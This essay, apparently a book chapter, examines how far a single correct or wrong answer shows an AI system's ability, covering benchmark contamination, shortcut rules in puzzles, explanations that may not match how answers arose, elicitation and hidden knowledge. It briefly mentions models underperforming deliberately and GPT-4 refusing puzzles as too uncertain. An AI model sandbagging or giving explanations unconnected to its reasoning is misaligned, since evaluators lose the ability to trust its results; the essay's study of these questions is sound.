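The last alternative explanation is that a person chose which answer to show. Someone may have asked the system ten sums and posted only the one it got right, or replied "check that again" to two wrong answers and quoted only the third. A screenshot doesn't show this. How much it weakens the evidence depends on the number of attempts, which a reader seldom knows.

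### Answers that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he had missed, and that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician, but it is a different ability from proving a theorem.

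The episode showed that one claim lacked evidence, not that AI systems couldn't solve open Erdős problems, and they have since solved some. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 conjectures from the Erdős list. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five of them, and mathematicians verified these solutions. Feng and colleagues also searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had reproduced a published proof. In May 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped solve an 80-year-old Erdős problem. The Decoder reported that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that nine outside mathematicians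 had verified the proof.

When a model answers a public test question correctly, it may be recalling the answer, because the questions and answers are widely available online. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for signs of recall on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

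Reddy and Karmakar began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8 per cent of questions overall and 18.1 per cent in science, technology and mathematics. The rate for philosophy was 66.7 per cent, but that was only six of nine questions. They also estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. They calculated this gain, rather than measuring it, by multiplying each category's accuracy by its contamination rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

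They then had GPT-4o write two new versions of 100 other questions, a paraphrase and an indirect version that described people and things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across the six models was 61.5 per cent on the originals, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions. A model that recalled the original wording would show such a drop, but so would one that knew the subject and found the indirect versions harder because it first had to work out who or what they described. GPT-4o scored higher on its own paraphrases (67.7 per cent) than on the originals (58.8 per cent). The largest drops by subject were 19.8 points, in law and in ethics, but each subject had only about 17 questions. The subject scores also imply an average of 66 per cent on the originals, which doesn't match the 61.5 per cent average across models.

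In the last experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the *wrong* options in a question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it for the hidden text. Understanding a subject helps someone work out the right answer, but it helps less with guessing exactly how an examiner worded a wrong one. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2 per cent of cases on average, and matched at least half of its words or word parts in 45.8 per cent. In a second version, they correctly supplied a word missing from the question itself 47.4 per cent of the time. At least one of these tests flagged 72.5 per cent of questions.

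That does not mean the models had memorised 72.5 per cent of the exam. Reddy and Karmakar compare their results with a baseline close to random guessing, but a well-read person who had never seen a question could often fill in its missing word. If the visible options were 10, 20 and 40, that person might also guess that the hidden one was 30. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option exactly, but it partly matched 76.6 per cent of them. It got only 29.2 per cent of the original questions right, when blind guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the gist of the exam without the wording, but software that misread the model's longer replies could produce the same pattern.

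The study gives good reason to consider recall as an explanation for a correct answer to any public exam question, but it cannot show whether a model recalled a particular answer. This limitation matters less when someone writes a new question or changes the numbers in an old one, because the model is less likely to have seen the answer.

### Right grids from unintended rules

An AI system can use a shortcut even on a question that nobody has asked before. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has a few demonstrations in which one grid of coloured cells turns into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is related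 to ARC but simpler. François Chollet designed ARC in 2019 to measure humanlike reasoning, and AI models have since overtaken people on it.

Nearly all studies of such puzzles count only correct grids. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule in words as well as the grid. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, giving each puzzle either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as an image. They tested the models with and without letting them run Python code, and o3 at both low and medium reasoning effort. Each model had one attempt per puzzle in each condition. The human figures came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images.

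Team members then sorted the rules by hand. They classed a rule as intended if it captured the puzzle designers' idea, unintended if it fitted all the demonstrations but relied on something else, and incorrect if it did not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle the solver had to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. It gave the right grid, but it is a shortcut because it ignores position. In an invented row of colours numbered 3, 5 and 8, the middle number and the second smallest are both 5. If the same colours are in the order 5, 3, 8, the middle number is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

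The table shows the results at medium effort with Python available.

| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% (text) | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% (text) | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% (text) | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (images) | 73.0% | incomplete data |

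Without Python, o3 did slightly better on text, at 77.1 per cent, which is above the human figure. But inferring from a correct grid that o3 had grasped the intended idea would have been wrong about one time in four, compared with about one time in fourteen for people. People's rules also referred more to objects and shapes, while the models' rules referred more to cells, rows and values.

On images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, in Gemini's case four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid, for example, so a model could recognise the rule and still get the grid wrong. Letting o3 run Python raised its score on images from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent, probably because it could use image-processing software. Counting only correct grids would have overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts on text and underestimated it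 on images.

The table's comparison with people is less certain than it looks. The earlier study collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind correct human grids. People might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen numbers instead of colours, but nobody has tested this. Classifying the rules took judgement, though four people who independently classified the same 192 rules agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

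The stated rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times, the classification of its rule stayed the same across all three runs in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare. So an unintended rule in one response doesn't show that the model always solves the puzzle that way. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a correct grid still cannot show which rule produced it.

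### What an explanation adds

Many responses include an explanation, and a clear one makes a correct answer much more persuasive. But the model generates the explanation the same way as the rest of the text, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer. A model that recalls a published solution may well recall the published explanation too.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often language models' actions were effective with how often their explanations were correct. One task was to improve the settings of a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. Much of what determines the result in that task is hidden, and the models' actions were effective more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. The other task was to tune the settings for training a machine-learning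 model, where the relevant signals are easier to observe. There the explanations were correct more often than the actions were effective, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have detected either problem from their fluency.

The experiments covered only those two tasks, and Chacón Sartori's estimate of the combined 61-point swing is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 91 points. Still, the results fit a distinction he borrows from Lipton between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that developers train language models to produce text that people find compelling, and that this training favours lovely explanations.

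An explanation is more useful when it makes a claim that the reader can check. If the explanation for why 391 is not prime is that it equals 17 times 23, the reader can multiply the two numbers, and a system that answers "not prime" every time would have had trouble supplying them. An explanation that 391 "fails the standard tests for primality" adds nothing. Anyone can check the rules in ConceptARC by applying them to a grid. Beger and colleagues found that the model's grid followed from its stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined, including cases where both were wrong. This consistency makes the rule a reasonable guide to what the model would do with a different grid, though it does not prove that the network computed one from the other.

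When a system gives a correct answer with a plainly wrong explanation, it becomes more plausible that the answer came from luck, recall or a shortcut. But Chacón Sartori's compiler results suggest that a system can be good at a task and bad at explaining it.

### When doubt becomes a reflex

A reader who knows all these rival explanations can explain away any success by saying that the model remembered an old question or had seen something similar to a new one. Gilestro, who studies insect brains at Imperial College London, calls this the mimicry trap. The sceptic starts out committed to the view that some kind of entity cannot have a certain capacity. When the entity does something that would count as evidence of that capacity in anyone else, the sceptic reclassifies it as imitation, contamination or pattern-matching. Gilestro accepts that each of these reclassifications can be reasonable,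 but they become a trap when the sceptic uses them so that no evidence could change the verdict.

Gilestro's most striking example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical poetry in the eighteenth century. Printers doubted that she had written it, so eighteen prominent men questioned her and then signed a statement that she had. White poets faced no such tribunal, but the suspicion that someone else had written the poems could at least be tested, and she passed. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", an objection that no poem of hers could have answered. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the structure of the arguments, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything at stake in debates about AI.

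To tell honest doubt from the trap, he asks sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds. The answer has to be a test that somebody could run, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The sceptic must also agree to revise the verdict if the system passes. Someone who says that a system lacks "real understanding", but cannot name anything the system would do differently if it had such understanding, has proposed a property that makes no difference to any prediction, so evidence can never count for or against it.

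Gilestro applies the same reasoning to contamination. He considers it essential to check whether a particular question was in the training data. But he thinks it is a mistake to dismiss every success because the model learned from text, since people also learn by encountering similar problems. He also argues that Llama 3.1 70B cannot simply store all its training text, because its weights take up about 140 gigabytes, 30 to 100 times less than that text. He acknowledges that it can still have memorised particular passages and test questions.

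Millière and Rathkopf warn against a related habit they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is treating any difference between a model's method and a human one as proof that the model's method is not general. Gilestro cites a counterexample from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. The network added using trigonometric identities. People don't add hours this way, but the method was still an algorithm rather than a table of memorized sums. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a starting point for deciding what to look for in a model, without requiring a model to work like a person to count as competent.

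Their point need not count against the ConceptARC study, even though it measured rules against human ideas. Returning the second-smallest number is a problem because it gives the wrong answer when the colours change places, not because it is unhuman. If an unintended rule kept working however the puzzle varied, the model would be competent at that puzzle. Its success would still be poor evidence of *humanlike* abstraction, which ARC was supposed to measure. Beger and colleagues themselves say that unintended rules are not incorrect, and that unhuman reasoning is sometimes desirable in science.

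Gilestro's argument is persuasive against people who would reject any evidence, but it doesn't make a single correct answer stronger evidence. It does provide a useful test for rival explanations, which is whether they predict anything that real addition would not. "It adds the columns without carrying" passes, because it predicts that the same system will say that 48 + 36 is 74. "It is only imitating addition" predicts nothing, so a judge can ignore it until somebody says how imitation would differ from real addition.

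### When one success is strong evidence

A single output can rule out most rival explanations when it is new, so that the system cannot have copied it, when it is easy to check, and when a system without the ability would almost never produce it. The correct reply that 391 is not prime is easy to check, but a system could have copied or guessed it.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Smithsonian Magazine traces the conjecture's present form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, and in 1998 Stephen Smale included it in a list of 18 major problems for the next century. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into several others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point.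 If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible close to any point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant must be reversible everywhere, so different inputs never give the same output.

Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule. It takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, to these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
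- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, a reader can check by hand that the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input. Several mathematicians confirmed the result independently, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but still open in two.

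Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why the counterexample is unlikely to have been found by chance. The map's polynomials go up to degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have terms up to degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish at once. But three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. Tao concludes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such an example.

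Tao's post explains the structure behind the apparent miracle. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different inputs lead to the same output. But if the linear expression shares no root with the quadratic, the two factors can still be told apart after a small change to the inputs, so the map is reversible nearby. It is still surprising that, on a well-chosen slice, three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe all the inputs. Tao's estimate therefore applies to a blind search through general polynomials. Someone who thought of multiplying factors would have far fewer possibilities to try, but thinking of that is a large part of the ability in question.

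Recall is a poor explanation too, since there was no published counterexample. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that when Claude was asked, shortly after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, it replied that the question was mistaken because the problem was still open. The system may still have used published work. A commenter in j2kun's thread on the forum Hacker News thought that a related construction by the mathematician Vitushkin was probably in the training data, but also understood Tao to say that there was a gap between it and the counterexample. Mathematicians normally use earlier work to cross such gaps.

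The counterexample also needed no explanation to count as evidence. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it gave the "how" without the "why". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed and told Mashable that it mostly showed there are "a lot of polynomials". Both complaints are about how much people can learn from the result, not whether it is correct.

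Human help is much harder to rule out. Alpöge and Mathew are both mathematicians, and The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes another, Bartosz Naskręcki, cautioning that the result did not come from a one-line prompt. Two days after the announcement, Alpöge had not published the conversation, so outsiders could not see how many attempts it took or what hints it contained. An outsider then wrote *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a guide to reproducing the result with the model. Its hints include working in three dimensions instead of two, looking for a map that sends three inputs to each output, and avoiding certain standard ways of rewriting the problem. The writer doubted a summary of these ideas would be enough for Fable to succeed consistently. The answer was public by then, so hints like these could steer the model away from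 dead ends that Alpöge may have had to explore.

The number of attempts matters less here than it would for a sum. If Alpöge ran the model a thousand times, that would affect our estimate of its reliability, but a thousand blind guesses would in practice have been no more likely to succeed than one. The hints matter more, because they affect whether the model has the ability on its own. The counterexample is very strong evidence that an expert working with Fable 5 could settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Whether it is also evidence that Fable 5 could have done so from the statement of the conjecture alone depends on what was in the conversation.

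## Explaining a wrong answer

A system that answers "74" to "What is 48 + 36?" may be unable to add. But a system that can add might also give this answer because it sampled a wrong token by chance, misread the question, declined to try, or had too little room to work out the sum. A competent system can also appear to fail when its correct answer is marked wrong.

The particular mistake can help a reader choose between explanations, because there are more possible wrong answers than right ones. If the prompt asks for 48 + 36, forgetting to carry gives 74. Subtracting gives 12, which suggests a misread sign, and joining the numbers gives 4836, which suggests that the system treated them as text. A reply such as "I can only help with orders" is probably not an attempt at the sum.

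### Accidents and misunderstandings

Asking again usually shows whether a wrong answer was an unlucky sample, but not if the operator has set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. A commenter in the thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that the model will then repeat its wrong answer every time, even if drawing several random answers and ranking them would nearly always have found the right one. A fault in a provider's servers can also persist when the user asks again, as happened with Anthropic's "sticky" routing.

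A misreading can be hard to tell from a marking error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver must change a new string in the same way. For example, if "f g h i" becomes "f g h j", most people change "e f g h" to "e f g i", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell give "e f g j" as an example of an overly literal answer, which follows the rule "replace the last letter with j". That rule also fits the example, and they accept that such puzzles have no single correct answer, but they still count the answer as an error.

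Errors of this kind can be common. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-4 similar puzzles with a made-up alphabet that begins "x y l k w". In one, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters has the same effect. Applied to "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". When GPT-4 could run code, 23 of its 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule like this one. In Lewis and Mitchell's research, 39 per cent of people's errors did.

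GPT-4 also sometimes refused to answer, on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain. Webb and colleagues asked again until it answered. That is reasonable when studying whether GPT-4 can solve the puzzles, since a refusal is not an attempt, but a user who asked once would have seen only the refusal.

A model may also imitate a less able person. Its training text includes the work of confused people as well as experts, and it learned to predict both. If a prompt looks like a struggling pupil's homework, a pupil's mistake may be the most probable continuation. This was a particular worry with early models such as GPT-3, because users often gave them text to continue instead of a question to answer. A model may even underperform deliberately, which a reader is unlikely to detect from a single wrong answer.

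### Demands that the question adds

Millière and Rathkopf divide the auxiliary factors that affect language models into three kinds: extra demands made by the task, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network. Extra demands are familiar from research on animals and children. In the mirror test, for example, an experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether it uses a mirror to remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't mind the mark.

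The best evidence about such demands in language models comes from grammar. A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability it assigns to a whole sentence. If "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied", the model has learned the relevant pattern in English. The researcher could instead ask the model which sentence is better, 1 or 2. To answer correctly, the model must also understand the question, compare two sentences it is reading rather than writing, and match its choice to the right number.

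Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. There were four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from recent news
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", with 395 pairs
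- judging whether a single sentence is good English, with sentences from 735 pairs
- choosing the better sentence from each of the same 735 pairs

Hu and Levy worded each question in three ways. Reading the model's probabilities directly gave the best results, with a few exceptions on the first two tasks. The further a task and its wording were from plain word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the probabilities. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when given both sentences together than one at a time. They conclude that failing a prompted question of this kind is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

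In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For grammar and word prediction, they again compared prompted answers with probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with taking whichever listed option it gave the highest probability. One question was how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting.

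The easier method generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. It was also largely absent in the Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others. When Hu and Frank followed one model through its training, the model's abilities showed up earlier with the easier method.

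In the reasoning results, some of the advantage that weak models get from a list comes from guessing. Choosing at random between $3 and $1.50 gives a score of 50 per cent, while writing random text gives a score near zero. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, since a guesser would get half the pairs right by either method.

Most of the models in these experiments are now outdated. If the trend with size continues, a clumsy question should affect the largest current models less. This has also become harder to check, because OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

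Unequal task demands can also distort comparisons between models and people. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues (2022), described by Millière and Rathkopf, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences with no preparation. Andrew Lampinen reran the comparison in 2023 with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to match what the people had been given. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced in the original study.

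### Too little computation, and interference

A student who cannot solve a problem mentally may solve it with pen and paper. A language model can use the text it writes before its answer in the same way. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that this is too little for many problems with several dependent steps. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can use each one to compute the next. A prompt that requests "only the answer" prevents this.

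The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that this kind of excuse does not apply to language models. According to Hu and Levy, Katzir holds that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but that for a language model "further time and resources are of no use", so its mistakes directly reflect its competence. This is right about a single token, since the same network given the same text always computes the same probabilities. But when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning becomes part of the text it processes, which changes the probabilities of its possible answers.

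Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 600 letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. It got 64 wrong at low reasoning effort and 5 wrong at high effort, while the average time per puzzle rose from 9.1 to 11.4 seconds. Someone who saw one of the 64 mistakes and concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do such puzzles would have been misled by the effort setting. Models that take longer are not always more accurate, however. The slowest of the five models in the study, GLM-5.3, took 63.8 seconds per puzzle and was also the least accurate.

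In interference, by contrast, the network has a working method but something else in the network disrupts it. A bilingual child may know an English word but produce the Spanish one in a vocabulary test. Millière and Rathkopf's evidence comes from the small network mentioned earlier that learned to add hours on a clock face. It first memorised many of its training sums, then developed a general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers still reduced its accuracy on new sums. That accuracy did not fully improve until further training removed the memorised answers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even fully trained networks of this kind can run several methods at once, so a rough method may disrupt a better one.

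Nobody can see this in a chat window. A user can at most suspect it, for example when the system is given a familiar riddle with one detail changed and answers the original version. A system that had only memorised the riddle could make the same mistake. Researchers could distinguish the explanations in the clock network because it was small enough for them to analyse its internal workings.

### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

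Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since 2023 about whether an AI system's failure on letter puzzles comes from an auxiliary factor. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter puzzle. Critics suspected that it had seen similar puzzles in its training text.

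*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed counterfactual tasks as a general way to check this. These tasks change a usual assumption, such as the order of the alphabet, but keep the reasoning the same. A model with a general method should do about as well as before, while one that depends on the usual assumption should do worse. The models tested, including GPT-4, generally did worse but still beat chance on most tasks, which suggests that they use a mixture of both kinds of method.

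Lewis and Mitchell applied this to the letter puzzles. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in the prompt. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75.4 per cent of the time, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. As the alphabets got stranger, people did about equally well, while the models got much worse. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly with every alphabet, including the ordinary one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogy-making was often less robust than people's.

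Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled alphabets had added a need to count, because a model must work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. They therefore let GPT-4 write and run Python code. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles involving neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 involving letters two places apart, about as well as people did. Without code it did significantly worse than people. Ten of the harder puzzles, which required extending a sequence by jumping two places, support their explanation particularly well, because GPT-4 solved only the one in which it used code to measure the jump.

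Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded by the counting explanation. They argued that a solver can see which letter follows b in a made-up alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and that a solver who turns the letters into numbers is avoiding the abstraction the puzzles were supposed to test. They had also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets. GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter, even when letters had moved, and it gave the correct preceding letter 97 per cent of the time for letters that had moved. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting explanation. They point out that people must also keep track of how many steps to take, but can glance back at the printed alphabet while counting.

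The experiment with code cannot settle whether trouble with counting caused the failures, because Webb and colleagues changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it had no code, but let it reason at length first when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. Either way, the original failures were weak evidence that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy.

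Long and colleagues updated the puzzles. They used the scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' research and gave each model 1,200 puzzles, half with neighbouring letters and half with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
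| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier research scored 51.5 per cent on the harder set, so four of the five models beat them. It is no longer generally true that language models cannot do analogies with unfamiliar alphabets. But GPT-5.4 is a different model and may have learned something that GPT-4 had not, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 had the ability in 2024 and that counting hid it. Long and colleagues also used only one scrambled alphabet, and the puzzles had been public for years, so recall may have helped.

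Qwen scored 3 per cent and GLM 7 per cent on the harder puzzles that ask the solver to repair a faulty sequence. In the earlier study, all ten of GPT-4's errors on these puzzles followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of the answers they marked wrong may have been defensible.

### Answers that a model stores but does not produce

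A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its network contains the information needed for the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with three small models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked roughly 1,700 questions, such as "Who is this person married to?" or "Which company makes this product?", and sampled 1,000 answers to each.

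They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the model scores the correct answer higher. An outside score is the probability that the model would write the answer or would call it true. An inside score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not simply learn the facts being tested. *Hidden knowledge* is the amount by which the share measured with inside scores exceeds the highest share measured with outside scores.

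One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer first in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight. Anyone who asked Gemma once would very probably have seen "BMW" and concluded that the network had no information about who makes the bus.

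Across the three models, the probe found on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best outside method, from 14 per cent more for Llama to 57 per cent more for Gemma. For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9 per cent of all questions, although the model had never produced it.

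Whether such a model "knows" the answer depends on which ability is meant. It can recognise the answer, because its internal activity distinguishes the correct answer from the alternatives, but in practice it cannot give that answer to a user who asks for the manufacturer's name. The 9 per cent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because another language model judged which answers were correct, and one mislabelled answer can change whether a question counts towards it.

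In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in much larger models, without access to their internals. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date without reasoning first. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four versions of the question.

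GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. So when one of these models gets a Wikipedia fact wrong without reasoning, it has probably still stored the fact. Obscure facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than famous ones, but much less likely to be recalled. Letting the models reason first recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The four-question standard is strict, so some of the failures were facts that a model could give when asked one way but not another. A judge with a single answer still has good reason to ask the question the other way round.

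### Presence and absence

In a July 2020 post, reproduced in the discussion thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen reminded GPT-3 users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen added that GPT-3's failures had nearly always disappeared once someone found a better prompt and better settings. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found that a well-worded prompt with no examples could work much better than the standard method of showing GPT-3 a few examples of a task. A poor result with the standard prompt might therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

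On the standard analysis of "can", reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but no number of failures can rule one out. The maxim that success proves ability while failure doesn't prove inability follows from this analysis, but "prove" is too strong for a single correct answer, which may come from luck or copying.

The second half is more often misused. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* says that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. But a failure can still be evidence that the system can't do the task, even if it isn't proof. An angler who catches no pike in an afternoon hasn't shown that the lake has none, but catching none after a season with the right bait, in the places where pike feed, is a good reason to think there are none.

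*Elicitation* means changing the prompt, the tools or the time for reasoning to get a model's best performance. If a competent model would succeed half the time under good conditions, it would fail ten independent attempts in a row only about one time in a thousand. Ten failures on the same badly worded prompt are much weaker evidence, because whatever caused the first failure probably caused the other nine. Someone who wants to argue that a model lacks an ability should therefore vary the wording, allow reasoning, add examples, and stop only when the obvious ways to help have failed.

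Gekhman and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how far to trust repeated failure. On 56 per cent of questions, the model failed all 1,000 attempts, and on about a sixth of those questions the probe still ranked the correct answer first. For these models, a long run of failures therefore usually coincided with a lack of detectable knowledge, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. The 1,000 attempts also all used the same wording and gave the model no chance to reason.

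### When an excuse is testable

People can use auxiliary factors to avoid ever admitting that a model lacks an ability. They can blame any failure on a poor prompt, and if a better prompt fails too, they can claim that a still better one exists. This is the reverse of the mimicry trap, and the solution is similar. Anyone who explains a failure this way should name a factor that can be removed and predict that the model will succeed without it. Otherwise, the explanation can't be tested. For example, if a model can add but misread the plus sign, it should succeed when the prompt spells out "plus".

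Millière and Rathkopf's account of the grammar experiments gives two conditions for a factor to excuse a wrong answer. The factor must actually lower performance, which a tester can check by removing it. It must also be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Answering questions about grammar is separate from being sensitive to grammar, so the need to answer questions can excuse a failure. Forgetting to carry cannot excuse a failure to add if the tester counted carrying as part of adding.

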